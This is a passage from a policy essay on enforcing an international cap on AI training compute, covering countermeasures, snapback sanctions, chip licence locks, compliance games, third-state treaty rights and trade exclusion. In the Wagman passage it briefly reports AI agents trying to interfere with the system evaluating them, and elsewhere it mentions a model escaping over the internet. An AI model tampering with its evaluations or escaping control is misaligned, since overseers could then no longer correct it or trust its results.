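Drafters can rule out reciprocal violations. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention removed that option for its members by forbidding these weapons "under any circumstances" and prohibiting reservations. When investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons as a member, the other members gained no right to do the same. They instead voted to suspend Syria's voting rights in April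 2021. An AI agreement could similarly state that no breach releases other parties from its limits. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a treaty can exclude countermeasures in this way.

B might not obey such a clause. If it thought A's model would give A lasting superiority, it would probably start training its own, whatever the treaty said. Syria's chemical weapons never posed that threat to the United States. The clause would do more good with the smaller members, which have little hope of catching up with A and might otherwise use A's breach as an excuse for their own.

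B could also respond by suspending a different part of the agreement. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The United States then stopped sending Russia certain data and notifications, which it called lawful, reversible countermeasures. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's warhead limits. The limits survived for the time being, but each side was less able to check the other's compliance. Russia did not resume inspections before the treaty's end date in February 2026.

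### Responses in other fields

B can respond in another field, so that A faces consequences for breaking the cap while B still keeps it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and Iran's government endorsed them, the United States froze Iranian assets. Chatham House notes that the International Court of Justice acknowledged the United States' right to take countermeasures. The United States could hardly have responded in kind, because a state must respect diplomats even while taking countermeasures. The freeze is a good example of a reversible measure, because the United States lifted it for most of the assets under the deal that freed the hostages. But the hostages were held for 444 days, and a training run at the cap could take seven days, so it could finish long before a similar measure had any effect.

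The United States and China, the two likely AI powers, have used quicker measures against each other. In May 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China, during a dispute that also involved Chinese controls on rare-earth minerals. It lifted the restrictions in early July after the two governments reached a deal. This was a trade dispute, and the controls themselves became something to bargain over, which is a risk for a limit that is supposed to be non-negotiable. If one party can drop its sanctions in return for a trade concession, such as soybean purchases, the other can in effect buy permission to break the limit.

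B's choice also depends on what A needs from it. Withholding chips is the most relevant measure, because A can't easily enlarge its programme without more of them, but a state that already has 1,600 spare chips can still finish its first run. Trade measures affect more of A's economy, but they also hurt B's exporters and may conflict with other treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, normally need its authorisation before they withdraw trade concessions in retaliation.

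The agreement could create leverage by having parties share benefits, such as access to approved medical models, and cut off a violator. This works only if the supplier can withdraw access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sharing models in a protected form that the supplier could not withdraw. That would reassure the weaker state, but the supplier could then withhold only future models.

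### When compliance pays

A simple game shows how much these threats can achieve. In each period, A and B each choose whether to comply with the cap or race by training above it. Each receives *R* if both comply and *P* if both race. A state that races alone receives *T*. Each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. If A cheats, B notices after *L* periods, and both race from then on.

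By complying, A receives *R* in every period, worth *R* / (1 − δ) in total. By cheating, it receives *T* for *L* periods and *P* afterwards. Compliance pays if

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, complying is better than cheating if B detects cheating within six periods. The figures are invented, but the formula shows that the less patient a government is, the sooner its cheating must be detected for compliance to remain its better option.

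Carrying out the threat also hurts B, whose own payoff falls from 3 to 1 when both race. After a breach, both would be better off if B forgave it and they returned to the cap. If A expects B to forgive, the threat no longer deters A.

Responses in other fields are more believable because B would lose some trade but would not have to race to build something it considers dangerous. If sanctions left A with 0 per period after detection instead of 1, the right-hand side would fall to 0.4, and A would do better by complying as long as a violation would be detected within eight periods.

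### A lead that lasts

The game so far assumes that B's response can always make A worse off, which may be false for AI. A might use the forbidden model to develop better ones, and by the time B responds, A may be too far ahead to punish.

Let cheating bring, with probability *q*, a lasting lead worth 10 per period to A after detection. Otherwise A gets 1 per period, as before. With detection after one period, cheating is worth

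5 + 9 × [10*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 14 + 81*q*,

where 9 is the value of receiving 1 in every later period. Compliance is worth 30. Cheating therefore pays once *q* exceeds 16/81, or about 20 per cent. Slower detection lowers this threshold:

| Periods before detection | Cheating pays once the chance of a lasting lead exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 3% |

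Cutting detection from two periods to one raises the threshold by only about three percentage points. Faster detection probably helps more by lowering *q*, since A has less time to turn one model into a lead. Sanctions help a great deal only if they still work against a state that is ahead. If they reduce an unsuccessful cheater's payoff to 0 but leave a successful one with its full 10, the threshold with one-period detection rises to about 28 per cent. If they also halve the value of the lead, it rises to about 56 per cent.

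Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a different model. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of winning a race at *U*. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the probability that the first state to cheat would otherwise win, compliance pays when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* exceeds about 74 per cent. If *d* were above a third, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a state certain to win.

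The two models differ mainly in how much winning is worth. In the repeated game, a lasting lead is worth 3.3 times as much as mutual compliance. With that value for *U* and the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie's threshold falls to about 33 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to this value. They also note that governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI, which makes racing more tempting than it is in their model.

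Neither model covers an agreed relaxation, in which neither government wants to punish the other.

### Sanctions that return by default

B's government may hesitate, or its allies may block a joint response. An automatic measure settles some of these decisions in advance. The best-known example is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council provided for lifting its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto. The resolution therefore let any state in the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance", after which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, and no member could use its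 veto to stop their return.

Iran began exceeding the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019, a year after the United States left it. By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council of Iran's non-compliance on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep UN sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got only four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

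Russia and China refused to accept the outcome, arguing that the three European governments had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had failed to keep their own promises to Iran. Together with Iran, they maintained that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October as originally planned, ending the Council's sanctions. They could not stop the legal procedure, but nothing in it could make them apply the result, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil.

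States can also dispute who has the right to trigger a measure. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran, after it had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that it no longer had the right, and the Council took no action.

An AI agreement could copy the reversed default but would need a much shorter countdown, since 1,600 H100s could complete four runs at the cap in thirty days. It should also rely less on a government's decision to complain. The European governments waited six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, partly because they hoped to save the deal. A disconnected monitor or an unexplained gap in the chip register could start the countdown instead. The United States and China would still have to agree in advance to a penalty that neither could later veto, and each has avoided such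 commitments when courts were involved.

### Chips that need the other side's permission

Hardware could apply the penalty without help from other states. Aarne and Petrie, writing for ARIA, a British government research agency, describe AI chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would let the chip work only while it held a valid operating licence. If both A and B had to sign the licences, either could shut down much of the other's AI computing by declining to renew them.

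Suppose A trains above the cap on hidden, unlocked chips. B can't switch those off, but it can stop renewing the licences for A's declared data centres. A's commercial services then shut down, and B renews the licences once A opens the hidden site to inspectors. This response doesn't require B to train anything, and B can reverse it quickly. If the agreement authorises the refusal, B has no duty to A to sign the renewals, so the conditions on countermeasures would not apply.

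The licences would also help with chips that A claims to have lost, because B would refuse to license those chips. If A is telling the truth, it loses nothing, and if it has hidden the chips, they stop working.

Licences would have to be short. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months for updates to the chips' rules. A three-month licence would let 1,600 H100s complete about twelve runs at the cap before it expired. With a one-day licence, B could interrupt even a week-long run, but a diplomatic quarrel or a computer fault could shut down A's hospitals and banks within hours.

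The worst danger is that A secretly learns to bypass the lock on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign B's licences and become the only state with working AI data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority of the signing states extend the chips' existing rules, so that no single state could coerce the others by withholding licences. But with three signatories, two could combine against the third, and with only two, a majority requires both. They also suggest a basic mode that always permits small computations and perhaps previously approved uses. This would protect hospitals but weaken the threat, and they expect it to be hard to build into early versions.

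Another obstacle is that each bloc must trust the device. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc could supply its own security processor, with the chip working only when both agree, or that each could build the protective case for the other's chips. Even then, existing chips would remain outside the system for years because they have no such lock.

Aarne and Petrie think built-in rules that block forbidden runs directly could be less stable than a switch that B uses after a breach. If A breaks the lock on its chips, B's chips remain restricted while A races ahead, which raises A's chance of winning. Under an agreement based only on verification, B's chips are unlocked, so B can respond immediately. But such an agreement can also collapse very fast, because every state already has the computing power to start racing.

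A lock offers some protection if A and B agree to relax the cap. If changing the cap in the chips' software needed C's signature as well as theirs, the two powers could not raise it on those chips by themselves. They would have to bargain with C, break the locks, or use C's equipment to make new chips without locks.

### Whether states comply because of threats

Sceptics of international law hold that a treaty binds a powerful state only as far as someone can credibly threaten it. They can point to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The memorandum provided for consultations and, in some cases, for going to the Security Council, but it set no penalty for a violation. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On this view, the cap is only a statement of intentions if nobody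 can punish A or B for training above it.

The usual reply is that most compliance has little to do with threats. The American lawyer Louis Henkin argued in *How Nations Behave* that nearly all states keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all the time. In *The New Sovereignty*, Abram and Antonia Chayes attributed most violations to unclear rules or a lack of capacity rather than calculated cheating, and preferred help and persuasion to sanctions. Treaties also change governments from within, as officials write regulations, close programmes and build careers around the new rule. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years late, although no state had threatened to punish it for keeping them.

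Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered in 1996 that high compliance may only show that states sign treaties that require little of them. The more a treaty requires a state to give up, the more enforcement it needs. Their argument seems the stronger one when applied to a compute cap. The United States had already lost interest in chemical weapons, whereas the leading AI powers would be giving up a technology they consider central to their wealth and security.

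How much the parties need threats depends on what governments believe about that technology. In the repeated game, *T* = 5 assumes that a government gains by cheating while the other complies. If A's government were convinced that the forbidden model would probably kill its own citizens, it might put *T* at 2, below the 3 it gets from complying, and would then keep the cap without any threat. But its successor might think differently, and B can't see what A's leaders believe, so B would still want inspections and a credible response.

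Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. In Wagman's view, Washington and Beijing will not agree about surveillance or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help to cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman therefore proposes a pact in which they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps must slow or stop when the signs appear. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the better strategy.

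In the game's terms, Wagman wants a shorter *L* and a worse payoff after detection, and the argument is sound as long as *q* stays low. The proposed brakes are meant to keep *q* low by stopping development before a dangerous capability arrives. But the warning signs that would trigger the brakes are easier to dispute than a number of operations. Wagman lists attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations as one possible sign, and describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on whether such an incident was serious enough to apply the brakes, and the government whose company was responsible would have the most to lose by agreeing that it was.

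## What the law allows outside states to do

C's equipment may give it more power over A than B has, but C has no obvious ground for complaint if A breaks the cap, or if A and B raise it together. A and B likewise have no obvious ground for complaint against D, which has promised them nothing.

### How a treaty affects a state that has not joined

Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention cover states outside a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for such a state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept a duty explicitly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes its consent to a right unless it indicates otherwise.

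A and B can offer D money or chips to join, but under Article 52 a treaty that D signed because of an unlawful threat of force would be void.

D can also bind itself without becoming a party. If it signs the agreement subject to ratification, Article 18 forbids it from defeating the agreement's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This restraint is weak because D can end it by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

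A public promise can be harder to escape. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would. Australia and New Zealand brought the case, and France refused to take part. If D's president announced equally firmly that D would stay below 10^24 FLOP, other states could hold D to it, so D's lawyers would probably advise the president to call the limit a policy instead.

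### A right that the parties cannot take back

Article 37(2) is more promising for C. If the parties to a treaty give an outside state a right and intend it to be irrevocable, they can't revoke or change it without that state's consent.

Suppose states A and B sign an agreement with a clause in which each promises state C that it will not train above 10^24 FLOP. Under the clause, the promise survives the end of the agreement or either party's withdrawal, and only C can release them from it. Later, A and B sign a treaty raising the cap to 10^26 FLOP. Their treaty is valid between them, so neither can object when the other trains up to the new cap. But C's right is unchanged, and A violates it the first time it trains above the old cap.

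C would then be an injured state in its own right. It could demand that A stop and, under the usual conditions, take countermeasures such as suspending a trade treaty that requires C to supply A with equipment. It could do the same to B as soon as B trained above the old cap. A and B's consent to each other's runs would not be a defence against C.

C could get some of this protection by joining the agreement under a unanimity rule, which would let it veto amendments. With the irrevocable right, however, C would not have to admit inspectors to its own data centres, and it would keep its claim if A and B both left, whereas a veto would then be of little use.

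Such a right can have practical effect, as a dispute over French customs posts near Geneva showed. Treaties made after the Napoleonic Wars kept the posts back from the border so that the city could trade freely with the nearby countryside. The Treaty of Versailles, which Switzerland had not signed, described these arrangements as out of date, and in 1923 France moved its posts to the border. In *Free Zones* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the Versailles treaty could not take away Switzerland's rights, and France withdrew the posts from the border.

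In the same judgment, the judges said that an intention to give an outside state an actual right "cannot be lightly presumed". A preamble declaring that the cap benefits all humanity would therefore give C no right. A and B would have to name C, or a group of states that includes it, and say that the right is irrevocable. They should also write the rule in Article 37(2) into the agreement itself, because the United States has not ratified the Convention and lawyers are less sure that Article 37(2) reflects customary law than that Article 34 does.

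The clause could still fail, for example if C sold its consent. A and B could make this harder by giving the same right separately to several states. If each of ten states had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a relaxation, and they decided independently, all ten would agree only about 11 per cent of the time. But harmless changes would also need every state's consent, so A and B would want to list the permitted exceptions in advance. They should also keep the power to lower the cap without asking anyone.

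A and B might also reinterpret the promise, for example to exclude reinforcement learning. C could reply that it never accepted this reading, but it would be safer if the clause itself defined a training run. C would also need a right to see the inspection reports, since it can't object to a run it doesn't know about.

Finally, a court might not hear C's complaint. Switzerland won because France had agreed to let judges decide the dispute. C would have to rely on its equipment as leverage, and the right would mainly allow it to withhold equipment that it had promised by treaty to supply.

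A and B might each grant such a right to protect the limits from its own future governments, or from pressure by the other to relax them. C could also insist on the clause as a condition of a long-term supply contract.

### Duties owed to every state

C would not need a promise of its own if A owed the duty to all states. International law accepted this idea slowly. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, where it had introduced apartheid. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed the case on the president's casting vote, ruling that neither country had a legal interest of its own.

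Four years later the Court took a different view in *Barcelona Traction*, a case Belgium brought for the Belgian shareholders of a bankrupt electricity company. Belgium lost because the company was Canadian, but the judges remarked in passing that some duties are "the concern of all States" and that every state has a legal interest in them. They mentioned the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias 2024), a Chatham House paper, adds human rights obligations and most rules of humanitarian law.

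The United Nations articles on state responsibility divide complaining states into two groups. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the violator owed the duty to it individually, if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of every state to which the violator owed the duty. Article 48 covers states that are not injured but still have an interest because the violator owed the duty to a group that includes them or to the whole international community. These states can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make reparation to the injured state or to the people the rule protects, but they can't claim compensation for themselves.

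A duty owed to a group of states protects only the members of that group. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia was far away and had suffered no harm. Myanmar argued that only Bangladesh, where most of the Rohingya had fled, could complain. In July 2022 the International Court of Justice let the case continue because The Gambia and Myanmar had both joined the Genocide Convention, and each party owes its duties under that convention to all the others. Bangladesh could not sue because it had a reservation excluding the Court's jurisdiction, but the judges held that this did not prevent The Gambia from doing so.

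If the cap agreement had forty members, any of them could rely on this reasoning. Dias notes that the parties to a treaty, however few, decide what collective interest it protects, so a sentence in the preamble stating that interest would help. If the agreement were between A and B alone, C could not rely on the same reasoning.

A duty to all states would be much more useful to C. Suppose custom forbade training above a certain limit, and every state owed that duty to every other. A and B could release each other from the duty by treaty, but not from what they owed C. Their treaty would be valid, but their training runs would still be unlawful. C would therefore have grounds to complain about an agreed relaxation even if the rule never became peremptory. C would also have grounds to complain if B left the cap agreement, because under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention a state that leaves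 a treaty keeps any duty it has under general law.

An ordinary customary rule is easier to create than a peremptory norm, but states that object from the start can stay outside it, as D probably would. No such rule currently limits AI training.

### Whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI

States have a general duty to keep activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged crops in Washington State. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to greenhouse gases. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. The Court called the standard of care stringent and held that states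 owe this duty to all other states.

Much of this would suit AI, because the danger crosses borders and comes from private companies that governments can regulate. The duty also covers more than pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The Court held three years later, in *Corfu Channel*, that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, since no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on hazardous activities, which define the relevant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". That definition closely matches what supporters of a superintelligence ban fear.

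Applying these sources to AI faces serious obstacles, however. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and the judges based the duty to all states on a shared interest in the atmosphere and the oceans. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A system that escaped over the internet might not meet that condition until it damaged something physical, such as a power grid. The climate judges also relied on decades of agreed science, while governments still dispute whether a larger training run is dangerous at all.

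Even if the duty applied, it would require D to take care but would not ban the run. D could license its developers, test their models and train at 10^25 FLOP without breaching the duty. Other states could probably demand, at most, that D assess the danger beforehand, warn the states at risk and consult them. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court held that general international law requires an environmental assessment when an industrial project may seriously affect a neighbouring country, particularly through a shared resource such as a river.

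This would still be worth having. A, B and C could ask D for its risk assessment, and a refusal would be easy to prove. C could ask A and B for one before they raised the cap. But the two leading powers may hesitate to make the argument against D, because it would apply equally to the models their own companies have already trained.

### Refusing to recognise the result

If a ban on superintelligence ever became peremptory, a serious breach would create duties for every other state. Article 40 of the 2001 articles defines a serious breach as a gross or systematic failure to comply. Article 41, set out in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, requires states to cooperate to end the breach by lawful means. It also bars them from recognising the resulting situation as lawful or helping to maintain it.

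The duty to cooperate is the vaguest of these. According to the commentary, it was perhaps not yet law in 2001. The International Law Commission repeated the duty in 2022, but neither text specifies what a government must do.

Non-recognition is better established, mostly in cases about territory. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States and most members of the League of Nations refused to recognise the change, but Japan stayed until 1945. No state recognised Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in August 1990, but reversing it took a war.

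Unlike a conquered province, a trained model works whether or not anyone recognises it. The United Nations commentary applies non-recognition to situations that would otherwise call for recognition, which a file of model weights does not obviously do. However, the model's owners would make legal claims in other countries, and courts and regulators there could refuse them all. The owners might want to protect the weights as a trade secret, enforce contracts for access, use the model as security for a loan, or obtain a safety certificate for a product containing it.

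The duty not to assist could do more damage. States would have to keep the model out of their data centres and might have to stop repairing the machines it ran on. In July 2024, in an opinion on the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied since 1967, the International Court of Justice said that states must take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps maintain the unlawful situation there. They could still trade with Israel itself. By analogy, C could keep trading with A but would have to stop any trade that helped keep the forbidden model running. This distinction would be hard to apply to chip-making equipment, which A could use for any purpose.

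Non-recognition also has an exception for ordinary people. In its 1971 opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia, the Court said that states should still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would hurt only the inhabitants. If the forbidden model had designed a cancer drug, patients abroad would have a strong claim to keep taking it. But every such exception would give A some benefit from its violation. A might also use the forbidden model's outputs to train a smaller model that stayed within every limit. No existing case settles whether other states would have to refuse that model too.

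According to the commentary, an injured state can't cure a serious breach by accepting it, because the breach concerns every state. This matters for an agreed relaxation. If state A built a superintelligence and state B declared itself satisfied, all other states would still have to refuse recognition.

All of this depends on a peremptory norm that does not exist. A treaty could still create similar duties by requiring its members not to host, buy or license any model trained above the cap. These duties would bind only the members, but they would be clear.

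### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Article 48 lets C complain on behalf of everyone, but the articles leave open whether C may also break its own obligations to A to make A stop. Article 54 of the United Nations text preserves the right of a state in C's position "to take lawful measures" without specifying whether such countermeasures are lawful.

The gap was deliberate. In 2000 the Commission's rapporteur, James Crawford, proposed to recognise the right. According to Dias, many governments were hesitant or opposed. Some thought it would undermine the Security Council, and others thought the idea of a duty owed to all was vague enough for powerful states to abuse. They also doubted that anyone could keep the measures proportionate. Under an AI agreement, for example, forty states could each respond reasonably to one training run, and the combined effect might be ruinous.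 The Commission had found only six examples of such measures and called the practice "limited and rather embryonic".

State practice has grown. Dias lists measures against Myanmar, Libya, Syria and Belarus, and above all those against Russia after it occupied Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Most of the governments that froze Russian assets and restricted trade and investment were not themselves under attack.

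It is less clear that these governments thought they were using a right to take countermeasures. They usually called the measures sanctions and gave no legal basis. Syria, Libya and Belarus did not belong to the World Trade Organization, so refusing to trade with them may not have broken any promise. Some states also consider it lawful to freeze a foreign government's assets without relying on a right to take countermeasures. If a government believed its action was already lawful, the action is not evidence of a new right to do something otherwise unlawful.

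A few statements were more direct. The EU's diplomatic service concluded in 2022 that the law permits such countermeasures and that the EU's sanctions on Russia were an example. An Italian regional court agreed the same year. In November 2023 the United States referred to "lawful countermeasures" that it and others had taken to bring Russia back into compliance with the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. But it justified its own suspension of the treaty by citing a change of circumstances.

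Governments have also given their views in papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. Estonia, Ireland, Poland and Costa Rica support countermeasures by states that are not directly injured. Canada and France reject them. Denmark, New Zealand and Britain are open to some form of collective response. China, Russia, Iran and Brazil have continued to object. Dias concluded in May 2024 that there was not yet enough evidence of a right to take such countermeasures, although support was growing, especially in Europe.

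Since then, even the governments most willing to act against Russia have hesitated to go beyond freezing its reserves, although its invasion of Ukraine was the clearest violation in decades. In June 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and recover the money from the income on the frozen reserves. In December 2025 EU leaders could not agree to use the reserves themselves for a further loan, partly because Belgium, where most of them are held, feared Russian legal claims. The leaders decided to borrow €90 billion instead.

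A compute cap would be a much harder case. Ireland and Poland emphasise breaches of peremptory norms, and a compute cap would not qualify on that view. Estonia and Costa Rica take wider views that might include it. If A and B are the United States and China, C would be acting against two states, one of which has already rejected the whole idea.

### Helping the injured state

C may not need its own right to take countermeasures if B has one. If A secretly breaches the agreement, B is injured and can take countermeasures, and it may ask C for help. In *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five forms of collaboration and consider all five lawful if C has its own right to take countermeasures against A. The table applies the five forms to the harder case, in which C has no such right.

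| Form | What C might do | Is it lawful if C has no right of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent but coordinated action | Suspend its trade treaty with A on the day B freezes A's assets | No, because C breaks its own promise to A |
| Secondment | Lend B customs officers who work under B's orders | Probably, because their acts count as B's |
| Joint action | Run an operation against A's data centres together with B | Doubtful, because C needs a justification for its own part |
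| Aid and assistance | Give B records of the equipment it sold to A | Plausibly, but the point is disputed |
| Proxy countermeasures | Break a supply treaty with A because B asks it to | No |

The law gives C the least support for acting on B's behalf, which is where C would be most useful, because B may have little left to withhold from A while C has the equipment. Jackson and Paddeu find no basis in present law for a state to take countermeasures on another's behalf, and they reject the comparison with collective self-defence, in which an attacked state may ask others to fight for it.

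The International Court of Justice took a similar view in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had argued that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan interference. The court said that such interference could justify proportionate countermeasures only by those three countries, not by the United States. Dias thinks this passage may reject only what the United States did in that case, rather than every countermeasure by a third state.

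C's assistance could still help B a lot, since B might learn from C's sales records where A could have made the hidden chips. C should check whether it has promised A to keep those records confidential, because B's right would not clearly excuse C for breaking that promise.

### Unfriendly but lawful measures

C can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting itself to retorsion, which breaks no legal obligation and so requires no standing. C can expel A's diplomats, refuse visas to its AI researchers, ban its AI services from government computers, or decline to license exports that no treaty obliges it to allow. It can do all of this even after an agreed relaxation, when nobody has broken the agreement. A, B and C can do the same to D.

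The *Nicaragua* judgment also shows the limits of retorsion. The United States had cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota by 90 per cent and finally banned all trade with it. The judges found that these measures did not break the customary rule against interfering in another state's affairs, but that the trade ban violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A trade ban that is otherwise lawful can therefore be unlawful if it breaches a treaty with the target country.

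C has probably signed many agreements that limit its right to withhold exports. Members of the World Trade Organization promise one another not to restrict exports by quotas or bans, though they can invoke an exception for essential security interests. If C wants to keep its equipment as leverage, it should avoid new supply guarantees to A, B or D, or add a clause that releases it from the guarantee if the customer trains above 10^24 FLOP.

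The target may also call the pressure coercion. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, allows the EU to take countermeasures against economic coercion that violates the rule against interference. If D were an EU member, and A and B threatened its exports to make it cancel a training run, the EU might treat the threat as the wrongful act. *Nicaragua* suggests that A and B would have the better argument, but they might have to make it during a trade war.

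### The four cases

The table shows what outside states may lawfully do in each case. The middle column assumes the irrevocable clause described earlier, which A and B could create by signing it. The last column assumes a customary limit that every state owes to every other, which would take many governments and probably many years to establish. Retorsion is available in every case. In the last row D is the violator, so A, B and C may all use the responses shown.

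| Case | With no special right | If A and B gave C an irrevocable right | If states owed the limit to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach by A | Retorsion, and probably help with B's countermeasures | C can demand that A stop and take countermeasures | C can demand that A stop, but its countermeasures are disputed |
| Open breach or withdrawal by B | Retorsion, and help for A if B broke the agreement | C can take countermeasures, even after withdrawal if the right survives it | C can demand that B stop, even after withdrawal, but its countermeasures are disputed |
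| Agreed relaxation by A and B | Retorsion only, since there is no injured party to help | C can take countermeasures against whichever trains above the old cap | C can demand that both stop, but its countermeasures are disputed |
| Prohibited development by D | Retorsion only | Nothing more, because D never gave C the right | All three can demand that D stop unless it is exempt as an early objector, but their countermeasures are disputed |

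## Excluding violators and holdouts from trade and chips

If only C refuses to sell chip-making equipment to D, D may find another supplier, but if every supplier refuses, D must build the machines itself or do without. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call this kind of enforcement "outcasting", in which a group denies a violator the benefits of cooperation without using force. Outcasting doesn't require a court, although many treaties let a council or tribunal decide whom to exclude.

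Medieval Iceland had an assembly that judged disputes but no police, so it enforced its law largely by having an outlaw's neighbours refuse to deal with him. Members of the Universal Postal Union can similarly stop carrying the mail of a country that does not carry theirs.

Members of a compute cap cannot respond to a violation in kind, as members of the postal system can, because that would mean carrying out another forbidden training run. They have to withhold something instead, such as chips. A chip embargo should bind every member, because refusing to trade costs the refusing state money, and Hathaway and Shapiro expect states to avoid an expensive duty if the treaty leaves them free to do so.

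When all members must take part in excluding a country, an official body usually decides first whether exclusion is justified, since governments might otherwise exclude a rival on a flimsy accusation. The convention on trade in endangered species avoids this delay by having customs officers turn back any listed plant or animal that arrives without a valid permit, so nobody has to judge the exporting country. Even a state outside the convention can trade if it supplies equivalent documents. An AI agreement could similarly require members to refuse any shipment of chips whose serial numbers are missing from a common register.

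Exclusion has weaknesses that better treaty drafting can't remove. It has little effect on a country that has already cut itself off, as Burma's military rulers showed, and it is hard to use against a country that everybody needs. Antigua won a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against American restrictions on its gambling websites, and an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not retaliated when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. It bought 58 per cent of its imports from the United States, so retaliation would have hurt it more than its opponent.

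The members must also control the benefit they want to withhold. They can refuse to ship D new chips, but they can't stop it from using the chips it already owns.

### Three systems that exclude states

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators. From 1990 its parties could not buy these chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. They later also stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-parties. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so any country that stayed out immediately lost a large market. South Korea, which exported many products containing CFCs, joined in 1992. In 1990 the parties also created a fund that gave poorer countries money to change their factories, and China and India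 joined soon after.

Every UN member eventually joined, and the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the listed chemicals. The trade ban was one of several causes. Chemical companies were developing substitutes they wanted to sell, and the damage to the ozone layer was easy to demonstrate.

The same rules also help against members that fall behind, because a party that breaks its limits can lose its trading rights. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. A later breach was harder to deal with because it was secret. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas spreads through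 the atmosphere, but an AI training run leaves no such trace.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade according to how dangerous a chemical is. Members may send the most dangerous group of chemicals only to one another. Since April 2000, the same rule has applied to a second group, which has some industrial uses. Members may send a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-members if the buyer certifies that it will not use the chemicals to make weapons. These limits gave chemical companies a reason to support the treaty. American manufacturers warned the Senate that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

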